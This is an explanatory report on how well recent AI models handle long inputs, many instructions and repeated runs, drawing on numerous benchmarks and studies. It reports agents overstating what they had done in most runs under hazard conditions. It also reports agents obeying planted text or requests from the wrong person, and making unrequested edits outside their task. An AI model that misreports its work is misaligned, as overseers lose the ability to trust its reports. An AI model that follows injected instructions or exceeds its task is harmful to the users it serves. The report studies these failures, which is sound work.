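| MRCR v2, 8 needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
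| MRCR v2, 8 needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 (256K) | 83.3 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 (256K) | 97.5 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |

The largest gains are on MRCR. LLM Stats lists GPT-5, released in 2025, at 95.2% with two needles and 128,000 tokens. About a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the predecessor to GPT-6.2 Astra, reported 96.3% with eight needles and more than 512,000 tokens. That is about the same accuracy with four times as many needles and at least four times as much text. The comparison is approximate because the test has changed versions. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort level, so a user who pays for less reasoning may get lower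 accuracy.

Improvement has not been steady from model to model. The news site aigazine reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR v2 at a million tokens, up from about 18.5% for earlier Claude models. According to allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, the next version, Opus 4.7, followed instructions better than Opus 4.6 but was worse at retrieving several needles, so one skill can evidently improve while the other declines.

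Progress on GraphWalks has been slower where the model has to take several steps. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a nearly perfect score for finding parents in 256,000 tokens, but 79.4 for breadth-first search at a million. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 45.4 on the million-token search, but OpenAI ran that test itself, and Anthropic had changed the test. The published scoring gave zero to a model that correctly answered that no nodes matched, and the original prompt didn't make clear whether the answer should include nodes at exactly a given depth or up to that depth. Anthropic fixed both problems, so some of the failures other developers report may come from flaws in the test. Ordinary customers can't repeat the million-token runs because the problems are slightly too long for Anthropic's public service.

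These figures don't show whether the newest models have improved as much at matching by meaning. For long context, OpenAI's announcement gives only MRCR, and the Mythos 5 card gives only GraphWalks. The closest evidence is in Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's page that collects independent results. It lists a score of 81% for GPT-6 Astra on long-context reasoning, well below the model's MRCR scores, but doesn't break the score down by length.

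### Distraction and length

Researchers disagree about why long inputs cause errors. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes errors to length itself, even when the model has found the right passage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes them to failure to find the right passage. For the second study, researchers built NoLiMa texts of 10,000 to a million characters and required models to cite the planted sentence as well as answer the question. The citation helps show whether a model that answered wrongly failed to find the sentence or found it and misread it. A correct answer without the right citation may be a guess.

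The disagreement matters for the remedy. If finding the passage is the hard part, a search program can do it before the model reads anything. *UNREAL* (2026) offers some support for this. On LOFT, another long-context benchmark, models did better when they read a selection of passages, whatever its size, than when they read everything. But the selection is also shorter than the full text, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of length.

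*UNREAL* also tested inputs that all contained the passage with the answer, along with other passages. Passages that a search had picked as similar to the question did more harm than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages. A search program therefore shortens the input but fills it with the most confusing material. An agent working on one project for days has the same problem, because its history is full of old versions of the same file and test results that no longer apply.

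Agent developers have started to work around the limits of the context window. OpenAI says that the summaries Codex used for long histories could drop details such as why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can instead keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements missing from the notes. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens and uses its own notes to improve its work, but neither company gives an error rate for these claims.

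### From one instruction to hundreds

An agent has to obey the instructions in a long prompt as well as find them. The standard early test of this, IFEval, uses constraints that a program can check, such as a maximum length or a list of forbidden words. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) extended IFEval and reported how often GPT-4o followed each type of instruction when given only one. The model always added a title and always avoided commas when told to, but it got the number of sentences right only 73% of the time and one kind of character count 62% of the time. Many of the errors involved counting, which is harder for a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens.

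GPT-4o averaged 90% over the 15 types. If it had that chance of following each of ten instructions, and the chances were independent, it would follow all ten only about 36% of the time. At 99% per instruction, that would rise to 90%. Cutting the error rate per instruction tenfold lets a model follow roughly ten times as many instructions with the same chance of getting them all right. A small gain on a single-instruction test can therefore make a large difference to a user with a long list of instructions.

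In 2025, Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested models on such lists with IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified keywords. The strongest reasoning models of the time were nearly perfect up to about 150 keywords and then did worse. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68%.

Including a keyword is about the easiest instruction to follow, and agents get harder ones. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on agent instructions that averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Performance generally fell as instructions got longer or had more constraints, and models rarely followed the longest ones perfectly. So models that could include 150 keywords could still fail on a dozen constraints of the kind agents receive. Some of these constraints determine which others apply, so the agent has to work out what the instructions require before it can follow them.

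For the latest models, neither OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists IFScale or IFEval results. Researchers still treat long lists of instructions as a problem. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, from August 2026, describes "phase transitions" in how models cope with combined constraints, a term that implies a sudden drop rather than a gradual one. An agent that follows 20 rules without error in testing may therefore fail with 40.

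ProgramBench gives indirect evidence of how well the best models do. An agent gets a working program and its documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. More than 247,000 hidden tests cover 200 programs, an average of over 1,200 requirements per program. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the tests that Anthropic counted. ProgramBench has far more requirements than IFScale, but the agent can run the original program to check its work, which a model writing a report in one go can't do. The model may also remember parts of the programs from training, because they are well-known open-source programs such as SQLite.

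Agents also fail by doing more than the user asked. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, fails any solution that changes a file outside the task, even if the change is helpful. As Fable 5.1 reasoned for longer, it solved more problems but also made more small, unrequested edits, such as a comment in a neighboring file, so its score was highest at medium effort. Adding an instruction to be brief reduced the extra edits. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark with a message telling it to avoid unrelated cleanup, which suggests OpenAI expected a similar problem.

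Anthropic does report progress on instruction following in general. In its automated audit, Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards) was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. Such an audit covers more varied situations than IFEval, but Anthropic designs and runs it, so outsiders can't easily compare the result with results for other companies' models.

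### Instructions spread over a conversation

Users often leave out part of what they want and add it later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban et al. (2025) measured how much this lowers performance. They split the instructions for six kinds of fully specified task into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, and most of the loss came from greater variation between attempts.

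The researchers also gave models all the pieces together in a single message. Scores were about 95% as high as with the original instruction, so splitting it up had lost little information. The harm came from revealing the pieces gradually. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts customers by value, then mentions that closed accounts don't count, and then that "value" means profit rather than sales. A model that wrote a complete program after the first message had to guess at these details, and it may keep patching that program when it should start again. Laban and Hayashi concluded that models which take a wrong turn get lost and don't recover. The reasoning models in the study had about as much trouble as the others.

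Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but dispute the explanation. They argue that the model can do the task but fails because of a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. Their method for closing it reduced the drop considerably across a range of models. This supports their claim that the models have the underlying ability, since no change to the interaction could have helped otherwise. But the models may still be partly at fault, because a more skilled assistant might have held back from answering until it had enough information. Whether an agent can always tell when it has enough is discussed later, as part of the problem of ambiguity.

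OpenAI reports improvement on this fault. It says its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and forgot the original request or its constraints, while GPT-6 Astra adds the new requirement and continues the wider task. The announcement gives no score for this, but rerunning the 2025 experiment on current models would be a straightforward way to check.

### What produced the gains

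The companies do not say which changes mattered most. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description that could fit almost any new model. Better evidence about causes comes from experiments that change one thing at a time, mostly on smaller models.

Long-context use has improved partly because models handle position better. Many models mark each token's position by rotating its query and key vectors, a method called RoPE, so that a match depends partly on how far apart two tokens are. If a model has trained only on short texts, the distances in a long one are unfamiliar. Developers address this by training the model further on longer texts or by adjusting the rotations. The query-guided method in the study of small Qwen models adjusts the rotations according to the question. On NoLiMa, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from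 28.5% to 46.1%, so a good part of the original failure was not due to a lack of knowledge. The score still fell with length, from 56.5% at 4,000 tokens to 29.1% at 32,000. Compressing the prompt with the program LLMLingua-2 lowered the average to 19.7%.

*AGENTIF* points out that training data with long instructions are scarce and suggests making more from manuals, for example by turning a camera manual into questions and answers. Reinforcement learning can also help, since a program can score constraints such as a number of paragraphs or a required keyword. For instructions that no simple program can check, He and colleagues proposed in 2025 using rubrics, which break a request into separate points to grade. Such training is likely to help most with instructions that testers can also measure easily, so test scores may rise faster than instruction following in general.

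Longer reasoning helps when a model has to keep track of intermediate results. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models follow the rules of a simple machine that changes state with each action. Performance fell sharply when a single prompt contained two actions instead of one. Letting the models reason first used more tokens but recovered much of the loss, because they could write down the state after the first action before working out the second. Writing down intermediate results should also help with a breadth-first search, where the model needs a list of the nodes it has already reached.

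### Solved problems and easy tests

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on MRCR between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, so that part of the test can't measure any further improvement. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges. That seems fair for picking out a particular reply from a long conversation, but doubtful for using long inputs in general. Models mastered the needle-in-a-haystack test and then did badly on NoLiMa, which also plants one sentence in a long text and differs mainly in the wording of the question. MRCR problems are also easy to grade and can be generated by computer in unlimited amounts, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

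Remaining errors are shrinking at very different rates across tasks. On MRCR's longest inputs, the shortfall from a perfect score fell sevenfold in one generation, from 26.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the shortfall at a million tokens fell from 16.7 to 2.5 points for finding parent nodes, but only from 31.9 to 20.6 for breadth-first search. On ProgramBench, the shortfall fell from 13.7 points for Claude Fable 5 to 12.4 for Fable 5.1. Progress there could be starting to level off, but the two models are closely related, and some of the hidden tests may check odd behavior that an agent would discover only by trying unusual inputs.

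When a model's score on a test is nearly perfect, its remaining errors may also stop being random. Mythos 5 attempted the 256,000-token parents problems five times. In four attempts it missed one node, always in the same problem, and in the fifth it missed none. As with the agent that always failed on foreign-currency invoices, rerunning the model would do little to expose such an error.

Laboratories tend to replace tests as scores rise, which makes it hard to learn the level at which error rates would stop falling. The long-context sections of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) include only ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds a program. Anthropic has good reason to prefer it, because that task is much closer to paid work than the breadth-first search test, in which a model traces links between random strings. But Mythos 5 was still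 about 20 points short of a perfect score on breadth-first search at a million tokens, and the later cards do not show whether its successors have closed that gap.

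## Has reliability improved as fast as ability?

Agents complete longer tasks and use longer inputs than they did two years ago, but that doesn't make them dependable at tasks they could already do. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models and found that average success had risen steeply while reliability had improved only slightly. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that newer models succeed more often on tasks within their reach. Both findings can be right because one of the Princeton study's main measures gives a perfect score to an agent that fails the same task every time.

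### How the Princeton group measured reliability

Rabanser's group borrowed its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. The group divides reliability into four dimensions and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
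| Robustness | How much of an agent's success survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether successes get higher confidence than failures, and a combined measure (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm results |

The group used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. An earlier audit had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group kept only the other 26.

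Every agent attempted every task five times. For models that allowed it, the researchers switched off the randomness in how the model picks each token, so they measured only the remaining variation. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task. In other runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed names and date formats in the data. Each agent rated its own confidence when it finished, and a language model checked the record for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

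Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability to get an overall reliability score. They leave safety out of the average and report it separately, because 99 safe runs should not offset one catastrophic run.

### Small gains beside large ones

The 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, have average success rates from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The newest models on it are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all of which now have successors. They succeeded noticeably more often than the models before them, but reliability rose only slightly on τ-bench, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

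The overall score is a rather blunt measure, and the separate metrics are more useful. Robustness makes up a third of the score and had little room to rise, since even the least reliable agent scores 0.92 on it. Predictability makes up another third, and the Brier score behind it rises when an agent simply succeeds more often. An agent that always claimed to be 90% sure would score 0.32 if it succeeded 16.7% of the time and 0.83 if it succeeded 80% of the time, though its confidence ratings would be no more informative. Predictability accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the least and most reliable agents on the dashboard, and consistency for only about a fifth.

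Calibration, the match between confidence and success rate, has clearly improved. The least reliable agent scores 0.36 on it and the most reliable 0.93. Discrimination, the chance that a success got a higher confidence rating than a failure, has not improved with it. Guessing would give 0.5. The agents score between 0.54 and 0.75, and the one with the highest success rate scores 0.54. Its confidence ratings may be about right on average, but they barely help identify which results are wrong.

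Tool failures and changed formats did little harm to most agents. Rewording the instructions did more, even though a request to "end my plan" is hardly harder to handle than one to "cancel my subscription". The agents kept between 76% and 96% of their success when instructions were reworded, and the more successful agents had no clear advantage.

Agents mostly chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order, and their costs varied a good deal. Consistency also varied with the kind of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other, a wider gap than the one between the most and least consistent agents overall. Removing the 24 faulty τ-bench tasks raised success and calibration but did not dependably raise consistency, so those tasks do not explain the variation.

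Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones from the same developer. Rabanser's group suggests that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem, and so more ways for two runs to differ. Part of the explanation may also lie in how the group scores outcomes. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The score equals 1 if every run of a task has the same outcome and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Princeton researchers adopted this formula after four outside readers reported a mistake in the preprint's version, which gave 0 to any task with mixed outcomes. A task with one failure in five runs now scores 0.36, and a task with two failures scores 0.04.

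An agent that consistently fails gets the same consistency score as one that consistently succeeds. The least successful agent on the dashboard fails about five tasks in six and scores 0.80, while one that succeeds half the time scores 0.55. The four agents with success rates above 74% score 0.81 to 0.87, the eight between 44% and 72% score 0.55 to 0.73, and the three below 28% score 0.69 to 0.80. An agent's consistency score will therefore tend to fall as the agent improves from poor to middling, then rise again as it becomes good.

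That can't be the whole explanation for larger models. One agent that succeeded in 27.6% of runs repeated its sequences of actions more closely (0.75) than the agent that succeeded in 80.0% (0.63), and the sequence metric does not depend on whether a run succeeds.

### A measure on which newer models do better

McFadyen and colleagues compared three generations of Claude Opus, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and three of GPT, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and added earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges. They gave the models large token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly.

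They then split progress into reach, efficiency and reliability. A task is within a model's reach if the model solves it on at least two separate runs. For tasks within reach, efficiency is the number of tokens the model needs to solve them, and reliability is the share of runs on which it succeeds. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on all but HealthBench, the medical one. On three benchmarks, including the hacking challenges, reliability rose most on the harder tasks.

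A small example shows how this fits with the Princeton result. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks ten times each. The older agent solves two tasks every time, solves each of another four in two runs out of ten, and never solves the last four. The newer agent also solves the first two every time, but it solves each of the middle four in eight runs out of ten and each of the last four in two.

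| Measure | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on all ten tasks | 28% | 60% |
| Average success on tasks within reach | 47% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Tasks solved on all ten runs | 2 | 2 |

The newer agent is better, with its success rate rising from 47% to 87% on the six tasks the older agent could sometimes or always complete. But its outcome consistency is lower. On the middle four tasks, the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, yet both rates give a consistency score of 0.36. On the last four, consistency drops from 1 to 0.36 because the newer agent sometimes succeeds where the older one never did. Unlike McFadyen's measure, Princeton's outcome metric removes average success from the calculation.

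Consistency is useful to someone who wants to know whether a rerun will turn out the same way, and success on reachable tasks is useful to someone who wants the job done. A company leaving an agent unattended would most want to know how many tasks the agent can do every time, which neither measure gives. For both agents, that number is only two of the ten tasks, as the bottom row of the table shows.

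McFadyen's measure is also lenient because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions, up to 999, was correct. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model learned whether each submission was right. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, success fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. The gains therefore show mainly that newer models are more likely to find a solution at some point in a run, which is most useful when a verifier can recognize it.

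### Elementary questions, asked repeatedly

Tests from later in 2026 include the newest models, and some examine the errors that remain. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four versions of the same problem, and each model answered every question six times, without tools. The paper uses these answers to calculate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

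The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra led on this stricter score with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind it on single tries (91.2% against 97.8%) but more than 29 points behind on the stricter score.

If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 tries at a question right only about 70% of the time. It does much better because it fails repeatedly on a few questions and almost never on the rest. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of the shortfall came from questions it always got wrong. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right on all four, so its results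 varied on only 0.4% of questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, had varying results on 31%.

The share of varying questions has also fallen between versions of the same model. It fell by almost nine tenths from GPT-6 Astra, where it was 3.1%, to GPT-6.2 Astra, while single-try errors fell only from 3.2% to 2.2%. On these questions, at least, reliability seems to have improved faster than ability, although the margins of error, about 1.5 points, are large compared with these changes. Both measures fell by more than half between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the varying share from 9.2% to 3.8% and single-try errors from 14.3% to 6.6%.

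When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its 16-answer score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual questions. About 73% of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. Users can therefore avoid much of the unreliability on text by paying for more computing, but fixing the visual errors probably requires better vision.

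Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the test shows what failures look like rather than how common they are in ordinary use. Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 90.8% right on the original version of each problem, even after the researchers had removed problems that fewer than three of four raters could solve. The reviewers attributed every remaining human error to the rater rather than the question.

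### Equal scores, unequal reliability

Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly in how much their results vary from run to run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 programming tasks that engineers had written for codebases they knew well. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

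Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on all five runs for only nine of them. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and on all five runs for 15. GPT-6 Astra therefore succeeded on all five runs for 42% of the tasks it could fully solve, compared with 19% for Opus 5.5. The typical spread of scores within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra and 13.6 for Opus 5.5. A user with a good verifier might prefer to run Opus 5.5 several times, while a user who needs the first attempt to be right would be better off with GPT-6 Astra.

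This is fairly strong evidence that equally able agents can differ in reliability, though it doesn't show why. Within each model, the number of steps had little relation to the score, so the difference may not be due to shorter runs having fewer chances to go wrong, even though GPT-6 Astra took a median of 33 steps per run and Opus 5.5 took 160. Vrdoljak and colleagues also replaced runs that hit a step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5, so the published figures may slightly understate how often an agent fails to finish.

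They chose the tasks to be hard for current models, and middling success rates leave the most room for variation. Still, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) found similar results on other long professional tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They ran five agent configurations five times on 108 tasks. Depending on the configuration, the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail across runs for 18% to 46% of tasks, even after the researchers excluded runs that failed because of the infrastructure.

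### The same tasks with hazards added

Most of these tests repeat a task in an environment that cooperates. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, kept the task the same and changed what surrounded it. They took 618 tasks in a set of simulated apps, such as changing a password, and added up to four hazards:

- Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, for instance a different password.
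- Text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- A message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- An app returns an error that leaves it unclear whether an action went through.

When all the hazards that fit a task were present, the average success rate fell from 92.9% to 46.3% for the five strongest models and from 44.0% to 19.5% for the five weakest. The strongest models lost nearly twice as many percentage points, but a smaller share of their successes. They lost half, while the weakest lost 56%, so the result does not mean that better models are more fragile.

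With the hazards in place, all 13 models that ran each task four times lost more from tasks they now failed every time than from tasks they now solved only sometimes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 92.5% of the original tasks on a single try, but with the hazards it solved only 44.0% even when given four tries. Its results also became less consistent, as the gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time grew from nine percentage points to 27. Retrying is of limited use when an agent keeps obeying the wrong person. It also helps only if someone notices the failure, and agents overstated what they had done in 61.4% of runs, up from 27.4%.

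Results from later models suggest that at least some of this is fixable. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the original tasks (90.8%), but with the hazards added it succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average model lost 21.8% of its successes to the unclear error, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost almost none. Requests from the wrong person remain a problem. The average model lost 42.2% of its successes to them, and Fable 5.1's success rate fell from 96.6% to 45.6% when they were the only hazard.

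Lia and Dipta designed the hazards themselves, so the 46.3% is not an estimate of how agents would do in an ordinary office. The results also depend heavily on details of the design. Agents lost 3.6% of their successes when text was planted in an email and 24.3% when it was planted in a text message. But the test does show that agents with a high and steady success rate in a clean environment can fail as soon as the environment changes.

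### Counting as a possible built-in limit

If part of the unreliability comes from how language models are built, it should persist as models improve. Two Stanford engineers, Dai and Fan (2026), looked for such a limit in counting, one of the simplest tasks. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, they gave models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They tested 205 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

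Wherever a limit could be located, the model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then abruptly lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. The limit was 317 for Claude Fable 5 and 89 for Claude Sonnet 5. Over the years in which the models came out, the median limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold. For 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the counting limit was zero.

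Counting identical items is awkward for a model because each item changes the total, but the items don't show what the total is so far. Writing "50 so far" partway through helps little if nothing marks the fiftieth item. The three models that Dai and Fan tested handled loads up to several times their counting limits on tasks where each intermediate value had a name that the model could write down and find again.

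In six models with public weights, the researchers could still read a rough signal of the count from the early layers after the answers had gone wrong, but the later layers did not turn it into a correct answer. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra likewise found that they could recover the count from the internal activity of two mid-sized models that had answered incorrectly. The failure therefore seems to lie at least partly in how models use the information they hold.

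In the first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, from May 2026, Dai and Fan argued that larger models, more training and more tokens would not be enough, and that major improvements would require changes in architecture, such as persistent variables or external memory. In the more careful revised version, they call the link between counting and long tasks a hypothesis, and state that they have not shown counting to be either necessary or sufficient for such work. They do find that models with higher counting limits tend to have longer METR time horizons, even after allowing for general ability. That is suggestive, but it doesn't show that one causes the other.

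Counting looks like a weak candidate for a lasting limit. The limits differ between models by two orders of magnitude, so they depend on how developers build and train a model. They don't come from the situation either, since a person with a pencil can keep counting for as long as they have the patience. An agent with a command line could count the items in a file with one short program. If it had to retype the items first, it might still fail, because both models that Dai and Fan asked to copy a sequence began making errors after a few hundred items. The study does establish that a model can follow a simple rule perfectly for a while and then fail without warning, and that longer context windows and more reasoning have so far done little to prevent this.

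### What trends can and cannot show

A trend can refute a claimed limit more easily than it can establish one. GPT-6.2 Astra gives varying answers to only 0.4% of elementary questions, which is evidence against the view that language models must do so on a few percent of them. A flat trend is weaker evidence for a limit, because developers may not have tried to change it. Princeton researchers note that calibration and safety have improved noticeably, which they take as evidence that deliberate effort works, and they suspect that developers are not yet aiming at consistency.

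A falling error rate does not rule out a permanent floor either. Suppose errors start at 20% and each generation of models removes half of the removable errors. With no floor, the error rate falls to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. If one percentage point is permanent, it falls to 10.5%, 5.8%, 3.4% and 2.2%. The two series always differ by less than one point, which is smaller than the margin of error for the best models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Yet agents with a permanent 1% error rate could not do any job that needs 99.9% reliability. Testers would need far larger sets of tasks, with almost no mistakes in the answer keys, to find such a floor before models reached it.

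A trend also combines errors that have different causes. Gemini 4 Carbon's overall score on elementary questions rose by 17 points with more reasoning. Its errors in mathematics and rule-following nearly disappeared, but its errors in vision barely changed. Someone who saw only the overall score might have concluded that everything was improving steadily. Finding the difference required an experiment that varied one factor and separate results for each kind of question.

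## Do small errors inevitably add up over long tasks?

The best-known argument for a lasting limit is that an agent with a small chance of going wrong at each step will almost certainly go wrong somewhere in a long enough task. The arithmetic is correct, but it limits how long a task agents can complete only if the error rate stays above some fixed level and agents don't repair their mistakes. In experiments, error rates differ widely between models and often rise in longer tasks. Agents can repair some mistakes, but they leave many uncorrected even when the record of the run contains evidence of them.

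### Multiplying the chances

Let p be the per-step success rate, the chance that an agent gets one step right given that the earlier steps were right. If p is the same at every step and one mistake ruins the task, the agent completes n steps with probability

p^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

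To find the length that an agent completes with probability s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms. Then n · ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p.

An agent with an error rate of 1% per step has even odds of completing a 69-step task. With an error rate of 0.1%, it has even odds of completing 693 steps. For small error rates, the number of steps an agent has even odds of completing is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes that number ten times greater. A user who needs 99% success can rely on the first agent for only one step and the second for only ten.

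Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this argument to language models in a 2023 debate at New York University. Language models are autoregressive, which means they generate text one token at a time, based on the tokens before it. LeCun supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, gives the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, "assuming independence of errors." In a thread copied on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepted that training can reduce e but argued that it can't eliminate the problem. He thought a solution would require non-autoregressive models.

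Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if e is 1%, an answer of about 70 tokens has even odds of being correct. If e is 0.1%, that length rises to about 700 tokens, or roughly a page. Agents now write far more than a page and still succeed. On LeCun's assumptions, an agent that generates 100,000 tokens per run and succeeds half the time would make only about seven fatal errors per million tokens. So either e has become very small or most errors are not fatal.

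The formula p^n assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose an agent misunderstands the project in 10% of runs and gets every step wrong in those runs, but makes no mistakes in the other 90%. A tester who samples single steps will measure a 90% success rate. From that rate, the formula would give the agent a 0.003% chance of completing 100 steps, but the true figure is 90%.

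Real runs seem to lie between these extremes. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats the assumption that errors compound independently as a useful baseline rather than a confirmed law. According to the survey, long runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong, for reasons that researchers can't yet predict reliably.

It is also unsafe to assume that every step is equally likely to fail. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) illustrates compounding with a robot that reliably moves one colored cube but fails completely at three-step tasks. Compounding can't explain such a large drop, because even if each step succeeded only 80% of the time, the robot would complete all three about half the time. The steps must be much harder in sequence than they are alone.

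LeCun's version also depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that text unlike the training data need not be incoherent or false. An early mistake also doesn't make the final answer wrong if the model later corrects it, as reasoning models often do.

### The same easy step, many times

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the per-step success rate stays constant. To separate mistakes in carrying out a plan from mistakes in making one, they gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model got a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

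When models had to answer without reasoning first, all but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting every total right through turn 15. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect start, so the error rate rose as the task went on.

Either long prompts or the model's own earlier mistakes might explain the rise. To separate the two, Sinha's group replaced a chosen share of the earlier totals in the conversation history with wrong ones. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an inherited error could not by itself lower the score.

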